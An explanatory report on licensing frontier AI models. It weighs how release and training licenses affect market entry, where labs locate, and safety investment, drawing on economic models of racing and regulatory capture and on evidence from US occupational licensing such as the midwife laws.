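# What Licensing Frontier AI Models Does to Market Entry and to the Location of Safety Work

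## What licensing a frontier AI model means

Licensing frontier AI models means requiring developers to get official permission before they train or release the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a license as authorization to do something that the law otherwise prohibits. Governments already license doctors, banks, aircraft and nuclear reactors this way. Since 2023, company executives, legislators and researchers have proposed extending licensing to AI, and by 2026 both China and the United States had introduced some form of official clearance between a model's completion and its public release. Supporters expect licensing to make models safer, while critics expect it to shelter the large laboratories already in the market or push AI development to countries with lighter rules.

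### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. The term excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. For example, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) would leave a program that searches only for toxic molecules to more targeted rules. The paper's definition adds that a frontier model *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It uses "could" because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so a rule that waits for proof of danger may come too late.

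To build a frontier model, a developer chooses a design and gathers very large amounts of text, computer code and other data. In training, thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months while the system predicts the next word or part of a word and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, after each error. The result is in effect one computer file, and anyone who copies it has the model. Training a leading model cost over $100 million in 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for an American approval system, while running a finished model costs far less. The developer then refines the model so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful ones, tests it, and tries it with a limited group of users. The developer may release the model as a chatbot, as a paid connection for other companies' software, or as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may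 download and run. After release, customers retrain the model on their own data, connect it to tools such as search engines, and find ways of phrasing requests that bring out abilities the developer had missed.

A regulator can therefore step in at several points, and it must also decide, before anyone can test the models, which ones to review. The usual method is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10^26 arithmetic operations. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training a model of a given capability gets cheaper. According to *Certified Safe*, the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, the first trend cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 64 and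 the second by a factor of 4, or 256 together. A model that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost about $0.6 million in 2028, close to the $1 million forecast that *Certified Safe* quotes. A regulator that leaves the threshold alone ends up licensing small firms and university groups, while one that raises it exempts models as capable as those it used to review.

### Permission and its substitutes

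Governments have several instruments for dealing with a risky product, and they differ mainly in when the state can say no.

| Instrument | What it asks of the developer | When the state can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| License to train | Official permission before a large training run | Before the model exists |
| License to release | Official permission before opening a finished model to the public | After testing, before release |
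| Filing | In China, an assessment and an official listing before a generative AI service opens to the public | Before the service opens |
| Registration | An entry in an official list, with basic facts about the model | Normally never; the entry is enough |
| Mandatory disclosure | Specified information for the regulator or the public | Never, if the developer discloses |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing; the developer may offer early access | Never, in law |
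| Liability | Compensation for harm that a court traces to the developer | After the harm |

A license to release a model resembles drug approval, in that a firm may sell its product only after showing that it meets set standards. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that this is enough for AI, because thieves can steal a model before release, developers use new models internally while still testing them, and a firm might never release a model but use it to produce inventions and sell those. They therefore consider a license to train as a complement, which could require security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Precedents include the special certificate that builders of experimental aircraft in the United States need to fly them, and the registration, security checks and inspections required of most laboratories that hold certain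 dangerous pathogens.

*Certified Safe* combines the two licenses in a scheme modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above the compute threshold would apply for authorization, with details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of its capabilities and evidence of its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test whether the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would verify the results and state the conditions of release in its approval. Monitoring would continue after release, and the regulator could order a recall.

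A license can also apply to a company instead of a model. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required dominant platforms, including those offering generative AI, to hold a license to operate. The choice affects competition because an incumbent (a firm already established in the market) can use the same company license for successive models. If each model needs its own license, the firm bears the cost of licensing every time.

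The boundaries between the categories in the table are not firm. Guha and colleagues treat registration as close to ticking a box and licensing as review and deliberation, but they note that some registration schemes work as licenses. American pesticide registration, for instance, involves an evaluation of costs and benefits before approval. *Certified Safe* makes a similar point about recalls: a regulator that can pull any model from the market already controls release, whatever its title. De facto licensing means that release depends on official consent although no law requires a license. The American executive order of June 2026 is the obvious case. As NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out, the order says that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But Foundation for American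 Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both conclude that developers need consent in practice.

Voluntary testing is a milder arrangement than licensing. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release since 2024, and many other leading labs joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute.

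Liability needs no regulator, but *Certified Safe* gives several reasons why the threat of lawsuits would not be enough. A victim has to prove negligence, which is hard when even the developers understand their models poorly. A very large disaster could cost more than the company is worth, and the threat of having to pay loses force beyond that point. Courts also tend to excuse a firm that followed ordinary industry practice, which gives it little reason to invent better safety methods. These reasons support adding something to liability, but they do not show that the addition has to be a license.

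### Where the proposal came from

The idea predates the current generation of models. In a 2017 law review article, "An FDA for Algorithms," the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. In April 2023, Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND, told senators that the United States needed a licensing regime for AI models, including guarantees of security before release.

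Licensing drew wide attention when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to the Senate on May 16, 2023. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI projects above "a certain scale of capabilities" and have the power to revoke those licenses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon took up a similar message, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they test the models beforehand, manage risks and report incidents.

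*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, gave the most careful version of the licensing proposal. Its 24 listed contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and policy researchers. They described licensing at two stages, release and training, with a condition that later summaries often omit. In their view, licensing suits only the highest-risk activity, where there is evidence of a chance of large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens disproportionate to the danger. Whether models meet that condition is easier to debate now, because by September 2026 OpenAI had placed a forthcoming model, Astra, at its own "critical" level for cyberattack capability, which it says calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, according to Axios'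 *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

In May 2025 Altman reversed his earlier support, telling another Senate hearing that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous" for the American position in AI. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) compares this with his earlier testimony. By September 2026 he was calling the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process". Large labs seem to have no fixed interest in licensing, and their position may depend on who would run the system and how strong their rivals are.

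### Three predictions

In June 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing entrenches large labs, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. If only licensed companies may build the best models, they wrote, a handful of firms will dominate the market. Those firms will also gain influence in policy debates, since they can dismiss critics as outsiders who lack their expertise. Kapoor and Narayanan regarded the lobbying for licenses as a case of regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator is bent to serve the firms it is meant to control. They also saw a safety risk, because when thousands of applications run on one model, a single weakness exposes all of them.

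*Certified Safe* accepts that approval could burden small and new firms, which may be unable to afford the process and may have to provide more evidence than companies the regulator has dealt with for years. But it calls this a "shallow challenge", arguing that few small firms train models near the threshold and that several entrants had large investments behind them. Elon Musk's xAI, a recent entrant, was valued at $24 billion in May 2024. The paper proposes helping entrants with subsidies, which applicants' fees could fund, and closer involvement by the regulator. This reply holds as long as the threshold keeps up with falling costs. Once a $1 million model needs the same approval as a $1 billion model, the fixed cost of compliance, which does not grow with the size of the firm, could easily exceed the cost of the model itself.

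**Licensing drives labs abroad.** The best-known statement of this argument is again Altman's. On May 24, 2023, eight days after asking the Senate for licenses, he warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union because of its regulation of AI. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) opens with this episode. The threat concerned European rules in general, and because OpenAI was based in San Francisco, it was more about giving up a market than about moving research. Much of the later argument blurs that difference. A lab can escape a rule on training by training elsewhere, but it can escape a rule on sales only by giving up the customers in that territory.

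Licensing could also help foreign competitors gain ground even if no developer moves abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (June 2026) warned that American limits on releasing and exporting models threatened to slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. *Certified Safe* takes this danger more seriously than the burden on small firms. It calls the delay caused by approval a "deep challenge", because leads in AI last less than a year and a regulator may be unable to speed up reviews without making them less reliable.

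**Licensing raises the minimum level of safety.** *Certified Safe* also gives the fullest statement of this view. Competition rewards developers that shorten testing to reach the market first, and most of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. An approval requirement removes that reward because developers cannot sell an untested model. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) argues that firms would test more under such a requirement because a regulator probably demands more evidence than a firm would demand of itself.

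Whether more testing improves safety depends on the tests. Guha and colleagues doubt that a regulator can write good standards for a model without knowing what people will use it for. Kapoor and Narayanan object that malicious developers will ignore the license. Anderljung and colleagues are sympathetic to licensing but worry that heavy regulation could burden research on reliability and safety. It is also unclear who would do the additional work. *Certified Safe* cites figures showing that about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government. It suggests that applicants could do much of the testing, with the regulator keeping a smaller number of expert supervisors. A license on those terms might well increase safety work, but most of that work would still happen inside the labs seeking approval.

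### Why the evidence comes partly from other industries

Evidence from AI alone can't settle any of these predictions. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and the American arrangements date from 2026. Few firms train frontier models, so one or two arrivals or departures could look like a trend, and chip prices, investment and export controls were changing in the same years. Older industries have had licensing for decades and include thousands of firms.

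A long safety record does not by itself show how much certification contributed to it. *Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024 and more than ten million flights a year, as proof that approval works. But aircraft and pilot training also improved over the same period, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes.

Economists isolate a rule's effect by comparing how places or products that came under the rule changed with how similar ones outside it changed over the same period. If the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, the difference between their changes is the effect of the rule.

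Research of this kind can answer narrow questions well. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements took effect, but this does not show whether investors were safer.

Applying such results to AI takes care, and Carpenter and Ezell list ways in which the comparison with drugs fits badly. A pill has a fixed formula, while a model changes whenever someone retrains it or connects it to a new tool. AI also involves what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put a probability on the possible harms. Aviation regulators can work from thousands of specific requirements, down to a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots collapse, because they have long experience of how flights go wrong. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. Evidence about entry and relocation should therefore apply to AI better than evidence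 about safety. A fee or a year's delay affects a firm's budget in much the same way whatever the firm sells, but the safety gained from a license depends on whether the regulator knows what to test for.

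## How a license changes the choice to enter, to move and to spend on safety

Before a developer builds a frontier model, it compares what the model might earn with what it will cost. A license to release the model changes both sides of that comparison, and a short formula keeps the effects apart:

expected gain = p × V × (1 − dT) − K − F

A developer would earn V from a model it could release immediately. Training the model costs K, and compliance has a fixed cost of F. The government approves the model with probability p after T months, and each month of waiting costs the developer a share d of V. A profit-seeking firm enters the market if its expected gain is positive.

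### The choice to enter

In an invented example, an entrant and an incumbent each plan a model that costs $250 million to train and $10 million to take through licensing. The entrant expects to earn $300 million from its model, while the incumbent, which already has customers, expects $3 billion. Each month of delay costs either firm 5 percent of its expected earnings.

| Conditions | Entrant's expected gain | Incumbent's expected gain |
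|---|---|---|
| No license | 50 | 2,750 |
| License to release, certain and immediate | 40 | 2,740 |
| License to release, certain, after two months | 10 | 2,440 |
| License to release, 90 percent likely, after two months | −17 | 2,170 |
| Same odds and delay, but permission comes before training | 8 | 2,195 |

The compliance cost reduces the entrant's expected profit by only 10. Two months of delay reduce it by another 30, and a one-in-ten risk of refusal reduces it by 27 more, so the entrant does better to stay out. The subsidies that *Certified Safe* proposes for small firms would not change this unless they covered more than compliance, because the entrant would still expect to lose 7 with no compliance cost.

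The incumbent loses 580 and the entrant only 67, yet the incumbent still builds the model. A license's effect on entry therefore depends on how many firms have thin margins. Without a license, any firm that expected to earn more than 250 would enter. With a two-month delay and a 90 percent chance of approval, it would have to expect about 321. If no firm's expected earnings fall between those two figures, the license reduces profits without reducing the number of competitors.

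Giving both firms the same d probably makes the entrant's position look better than it is. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a company that adapts an incumbent's AI for its own customers and gets better at doing so with practice. Much of that know-how is useless with a rival's model, so the company becomes reluctant to switch. The longer an entrant waits for approval, the more practice its potential customers get with the incumbent's model. An incumbent waiting for approval of a new model can keep selling its previous one. But if every competitor has to wait equally long, customers have no better model to switch to, and d could be small.

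The chance of approval also differs between firms, and a well-designed license depends on that difference. In the formal model of *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a provider pays a fee to enter the market and then receives a payoff that depends on evidence about its AI, so it enters only if it expects the payoff to exceed the fee. If the evidence is reliable, safe providers enter and unsafe ones stay away without the regulator having to refuse anyone. Poor tests can keep safe providers out too. The entrant in the example, facing a two-month delay, breaks even only if its chance of approval is above 96 percent, so a regulator that wrongly rejects one safe model in ten would deter it.

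Some firms can currently enter the market because people expect less of them on safety. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent that must meet a strict safety standard to protect its reputation and a newcomer that can meet a looser one. Meeting the strict standard reduces performance, so the newcomer can match the incumbent with far less training data. The newcomer needs more data as the two standards converge. With settings taken from research on language models, halving the gap between the standards multiplies the data it needs by about eight, or by about fifteen once the gap is small. These multiples are only suggestive because they come from a simple statistical model, not a chatbot. Still, a license that holds every firm to the same standard would remove the newcomer's advantage, while one that exempts smaller developers would preserve it.

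The last row of the table shows the effect of making the license decision before training. A firm refused at that stage has not yet spent K, so the formula becomes p × (V(1 − dT) − K) − F. The entrant's expected loss of 17 becomes an expected gain of 8, with the same odds and delay. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favors making developers present their safety case before development begins.

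But a regulator can't test a model before it is trained, so it would probably add a second review after training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. If the entrant has a 95 percent chance of approval at each stage and faces the same two-month delay, it expects to lose about 4. That is a smaller loss than under a single late decision, but the investment is still not worthwhile.

A regulator can also soften the delay by letting a developer sell to some customers while it waits for a license. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) examines giving defenders early access while excluding attackers, together with legal liability for harm. Depending on the costs, the best policy may be to withhold the AI, stage access or release it at once, and a high cost of delay can favor a shorter early-access period. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, opening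 it first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress.

### The choice to move

Whether a lab can escape a license by moving abroad depends on what the rule applies to. A place-based rule applies to work done inside a territory and stops applying if the work moves. A training permit that covered only data centers in the country would be a place-based rule. A market-access rule applies to products sold or used in the country, wherever they were made. An origin-based rule, such as an export control, still applies to a technology or firm abroad because of where it came from.

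A place-based rule gives firms the strongest reason to move. In the example, the late license costs the incumbent 580, so the incumbent would train abroad if moving cost less than that. The entrant would earn 50 without a license, so it would pay at most 50 to move. Large labs therefore have more to gain from moving, although they also have more to move. A lab can also rent computing power abroad while its researchers stay where they are, in which case the rule shifts data centers but leaves most jobs in place.

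Under a market-access rule, a firm cannot avoid the license by moving its laboratory. Suppose that 30 percent of the incumbent's sales, or 900, come from the territory with the license, and that it can sell elsewhere immediately. The delay and the risk of refusal reduce the 900 to 729, and compliance costs 10. The firm can accept those losses or give up the whole 900. It would withdraw only if it expected sales in the territory of less than about 12, because the delay and the risk of refusal would reduce their value below the compliance cost. A territory with a large market can therefore impose a costly license and still get the products, but developers may skip a small one.

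An origin-based rule also makes it harder for a lab to escape by moving its headquarters, because the rule may still cover its chips, model weights or exports. To escape the rule, the lab would have to rebuild without the controlled technology. Leakage (activity that the rule pushes beyond its reach) then happens mostly when foreign buyers turn to suppliers from other countries.

A release license that covers only domestic developers delays them while foreign models remain on sale in the same market. A license that covers every seller avoids this problem but is hard to enforce against open-weight models, which users can download without dealing with a seller. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026), a study of when to release open-weight models, therefore counts both the harm that accumulates before release and the losses from delay, and allows for people finding substitutes in the meantime.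 If substitutes are easy to find, a license delays the domestic lab more than it delays misuse.

### The choice to spend on safety

The classic economic case for licensing starts with buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad ones and so pay only for average quality. Good sellers then earn too little and leave, average quality falls, and buyers offer even less. In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that this decline is a general feature of such markets and that a minimum standard improves matters in a number of cases, because removing the worst products can give buyers enough confidence to pay for better ones. He also found that a profession setting its own standard would probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that the decline is widespread but rejected the conclusion that licensing is always desirable.

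A minimum standard also leaves some buyers worse off. *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) treats a license as a required investment in training. The requirement tends to benefit customers who value quality highly at the expense of those who would have accepted something cheaper. In the AI market, a bank might gladly pay more for a licensed model, while a hobbyist might switch to an unlicensed one. The average safety of licensed models would then rise more than the average safety of the models people actually use.

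Leland's theory only partly fits frontier AI. In it, buyers want quality but cannot see it. Someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack, however, is satisfied with the product, and the harm falls on other people. Making buyers more confident does not reduce that harm. The danger to third parties is a stronger reason for a standard than buyers' poor information, but it also means that some buyers will try to get around the standard.

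*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies the economics of standards to an AI supply chain. One company supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies running customer-service chatbots. Both the supplier and the businesses can pay for extra safety training. The supplier's spending benefits every business, but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit through its fees, so it may spend too little. A required minimum raises the supplier's spending. The businesses cut their own spending in response, but total safety spending does not fall. If the minimum is too strict, the supplier may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the analysis covers errors such as bad advice better than the dangers that motivate licensing.

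Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak safety standard can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the businesses adapting a model. The original developer knows that those businesses must meet the minimum anyway, so it spends less on safety and leaves the work to them. In one numerical example, a standard for the adapting businesses alone lowers safety in two of three industries, and adding a standard for the developer prevents this.

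Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which treats safety costs more simply and leaves out competition between adapters. Whether or not the effect occurs, the choice of whom to license affects where safety work happens. Licensing the developer puts more of it inside the lab. In Tsoy's model, a supplier that serves enough businesses may do so much safety work that the businesses do none.

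### Racing at the expense of safety

Competition between developers can reduce safety even when all of them understand the danger. The best-known formal model of this comes from a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Several developers each choose a level of safety, and a higher level makes a developer more likely to avoid a disaster but less likely to win the race. A disaster leaves everybody with nothing, but every developer still has a reason to trim its safety a little.

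Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both test carefully, each wins half the time and expects 50. A lab that skips some tests is certain to beat a careful rival, but has a 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize, so it expects 90 and the careful lab expects nothing. Both therefore skip the tests, and each expects 45. An enforced license that required the tests would raise each lab's expected gain back to 50. Laufer and colleagues similarly conclude that safety standards on both developers and the businesses that adapt their models can leave all of them better off, because each can count on the other to spend on safety.

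But if the license covers only one of the two labs, the unlicensed lab skips the tests and wins. The risk of disaster is 10 percent, the same as with no license, and the unlicensed lab gets the business. A racing argument for licensing therefore works only if the license covers every lab that could plausibly win, or if the licensed labs are too far ahead to catch.

The argument also depends on who bears the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careful developers spend on safety and careless ones move faster, but only the careless ones suffer if something goes wrong. Each firm then has its own reason to be careful, so there is less for a license to correct than in Armstrong's version.

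Firms may also slow down without being told to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low and hold back to protect their own profits when it is high. In between, either outcome can persist. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices.

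When two firms start level with each other and with safety research, they do at least as well by slowing down together as by both racing only if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Here λ is the effective rate of disaster when they race, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which their profits grow when both advance at top speed. If safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, and racing raises profits by 20 percent a year, the firms do at least as well by slowing down only if the disaster rate is at least 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses. The public would presumably object to a much smaller risk, and that difference is the strongest argument these models offer for a compulsory rule.

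### Why a firm might ask for a license

Labs that would benefit from an end to the race have both an honest and a selfish reason to ask for regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry with political power could ask for cash, but a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share, while control over entry keeps the benefit among existing firms. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new major airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen for decades, even though road freight grew enormously and there were more than 5,000 applications a year.

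*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and regulators who know less than the companies make regulatory capture especially likely in AI. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capture need not involve corruption, because officials find it hard not to defer to the firms that understand the technology. The paper adds that other interests would also lobby a central AI regulator, such as licensed professionals who want a human colleague to review any AI output that competes with their work. Such pressure would burden the large labs too.

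Stigler's own evidence includes a case in which regulation favored small firms. When the government gave oil refiners import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day and the largest received 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. A license could therefore include terms that favor small developers.

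Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, add that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article, and adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. They also note that Stigler's data fit a more innocent explanation, in which states licensed an occupation early because it was large and the public needed protection, not because its members had more votes. Sam Peltzman's revision of the theory seems the most useful for AI. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains, even a rule that improves health or safety can weaken competition, because large firms handle its costs better, and this can happen without anyone capturing the regulator.

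In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, while critics warned that government intervention would mainly protect the established firms. A racing model and Stigler's theory both predict that leading labs would make this request, so the request is weak evidence for either. The terms the labs accept are better evidence. A clause that exempts existing models from new requirements, for example, helps incumbents without making their products safer.

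### Concentration without any license

The AI industry was concentrated before governments required anything of it, though critics of licensing often describe licensing as the cause. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several can, because it spreads the cost of training over more users. A lab that spends $250 million on training and serves 100 million people pays $2.50 per user, but if five labs each spend that much and split the same users evenly, the cost rises to $12.50 per user. Scarce chips, data and skilled staff strengthen the effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), a review of the research, put the total cost of a leading model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars and found the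 market still highly concentrated.

The tendency toward monopoly has not produced one. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear leader, yet three years later the heads of several competing companies were discussing how to slow down together. Their paper allowed for either one leader or a few. Large technology companies have paid the training costs of several labs at once, and a market this big can support more than one producer even if that wastes money. Vipra and Korinek correctly expected intense competition behind the frontier. By August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, according to figures that Xu and colleagues cite.

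At the frontier, a license adds little to the fixed costs that already keep most firms out. It would affect entry mainly through delay and the risk of refusal, which matter most to a challenger that has raised enough money to train a leading model but has few customers. Vipra and Korinek want the market to stay contestable, so that the threat of a newcomer restrains the leaders even if no newcomer arrives. An unpredictable regulator would weaken that threat. Vipra and Korinek also argue that leaders facing little competition need quality standards, including for safety, much as public utilities do. A license with clear tests and a deadline for decisions could enforce those standards with only modest harm to competition.

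The effect on safety is less certain, because more competitors can mean more racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources toward speed. Vipra and Korinek thought a concentrated industry might take more account of safety risks, although they shared Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about dependence on a few models. Concentration would not remove all of the hurry, because *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* traces part of it to discounting, the preference for earning money sooner, which a firm without rivals would share.

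The compliance cost matters far more if an outdated compute threshold brings cheaper models under the license. A model that costs $5 million to train and earns $12 million makes a $7 million profit. A $10 million compliance cost turns that into a $3 million loss, even if the regulator approves the application the day it arrives.

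## Licensed occupations in the United States

Many jobs require a license in some US states but not in others, which lets economists measure the effects of licensing. In 2025, 21.6 percent of employed people held an occupational license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71 percent among healthcare practitioners and 60 percent in legal jobs, but only 6.4 percent in computer and mathematical jobs, so the engineers who build AI models mostly work without a license.

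State licenses covered less than 5 percent of workers in the early 1950s and 25 percent by 2008. Furman (2016), in *Prepared Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, attributed about two-thirds of the growth to an increase in the number of licensed occupations. Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers at the time, also cited a count of more than 1,100 occupations that at least one state regulated. Fewer than 60 of them were regulated by all fifty states.

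An applicant usually has to complete a training program, pass an exam and pay fees. A truck driver takes a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test, while an electrician spends several years in classes and an apprenticeship. A state board, often made up of people who already hold the license, typically sets the requirements. Requirements for the same job can differ widely between states. Michigan required three years of education and training for security guards when most other states required 11 days or less.

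### Fewer workers, higher wages

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated the effects of a state licensing an occupation that other states do not. From survey responses by about 625,000 workers between 2015 and 2018, they calculated the share of workers in each occupation and state who held a government license. They did not simply compare licensed and unlicensed people, because license holders are older and better educated and would probably earn more even without a license.

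Kleiner and Soltas compared the same occupation across states. Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not. Suppose dental assistants earn 20 percent more in Minnesota, but workers in other occupations also earn 5 percent more there. The method would attribute the remaining 15 percentage points to the license. This is valid only if nothing else sets Minnesota's dental assistants apart, and Kleiner and Soltas admit they do not fully understand why states license different occupations.

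Kleiner and Soltas estimate that, on average, licensing an occupation raised hourly wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and reduced the number of workers by 29 percent. The last estimate is the least certain. It fell to 8 percent, too small to distinguish from chance, when they compared only similar occupations within a state, and ranged from 18 to 32 percent in their other checks.

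Those who stayed out mostly had little time to earn back the cost. The number of workers aged 25 or under fell by 48 percent. Employment fell by about half in the demographic groups that change occupation most often and hardly at all in the groups that change least. Similarly, a lab that expects to release models for ten years can absorb the cost of a license more easily than a newcomer with money for one attempt.

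Kleiner and Soltas then used people's choices to estimate who gained and lost. If higher wages fully repaid the cost of training, the occupation would not lose workers. They estimated that training cost workers about 11 percent of lifetime income and that higher wages recovered about 60 percent of that cost. To estimate the effect on customers, they looked at total spending on the occupation, which would stay level if a license raised the value of the service by as much as it raised the price. Spending fell slightly, and they concluded that customers would willingly pay for about 80 percent of the price increase, or roughly 12 of the 15 percentage points.

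In total, licensing destroyed about 12 percent of the occupation's surplus, the benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation compared with a ban on it. Workers bore about 70 percent of the loss and customers 30 percent, although the customers' loss was too small to distinguish from zero. The 12 percent estimate depends on values for how easily workers change occupations and customers find substitutes, which Kleiner and Soltas took from earlier research. Other plausible values gave losses of about 8 to 22 percent.

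These averages describe occupations that only some states license, such as opticians, who fit glasses. Customers valued licensing more in occupations that most states license. Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated from that pattern and estimated that a license adds about 50 percent to what customers will pay in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, and nothing in occupations that no state licenses. Licensing doctors therefore probably does more good than harm.

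The estimates leave out harm to third parties. Protecting third parties would have to be worth about as much as the benefit to customers to reverse the overall loss, which Kleiner and Soltas consider implausible for the occupations they studied. An incompetent barber, for example, seldom hurts anyone except the customer. The 12 percent loss is therefore weak evidence about a license meant mainly to protect third parties, as one for frontier models would be.

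The 29 percent fall in employment does not transfer to AI either. Thousands of people are nearly indifferent between entering an occupation and staying out, but there may be no frontier lab for which the decision is that close. A worker also trains once for a career, whereas a lab may need approval for every model. And when some electricians leave the trade, the rest have limited hours to take on their work. By contrast, a lab with a finished model can serve a departed rival's customers by running more chips, so losing a competitor would hurt customers mainly through higher prices and slower improvement.

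### The midwives

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that a license can save lives. At the start of the twentieth century, midwives attended roughly half of American births. Most had no formal training, and most states let anyone do the work. Twenty-two states and at least a dozen cities introduced licenses between 1900 and 1940. Anderson and colleagues collected death records from the period and compared the change in maternal deaths in states that introduced a license with the change in other states over the same years.

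Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births, when the average was 648. Midwives attended only some of the births, so the effect on their own patients must have been larger. Anderson and colleagues calculated a reduction of about 18 percent for those patients, assuming that midwives attended 40 percent of births and that the laws did nothing for doctors' patients.

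States with midwife licensing laws might have been improving hygiene in other ways at the same time. Anderson and colleagues therefore examined deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, which better general hygiene would also have reduced. Neither fell after the laws passed. If an earlier health campaign had caused the decline in maternal deaths, the decline would probably have begun before the laws took effect, but it did not.

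Several conditions made this license work. One person usually had sole responsibility for a birth, so a better midwife could directly change the outcome. The leading cause of death was childbed fever, an infection that attendants often carried on their hands, and the remedy was cheap and already known. Midwives needed to keep clean, avoid unnecessary intervention and call a doctor when something went wrong. Even states that required only basic instruction from a nurse or health officer saw deaths fall by about 5 percent. The effect was strongest in cities, where by many accounts officials enforced the laws more strictly. In rural areas it was too small to distinguish from chance.

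An AI license could have a similar effect if regulators knew an equally specific precaution and could check that labs took it. Protecting model weights from theft might qualify, since an inspector can examine locks, access records and computer networks. Tests for dangerous abilities probably would not qualify, because there is still no settled list of what to check. The difference between city and countryside also suggests that a license would do little about open-weight models if officials could not control who runs them.

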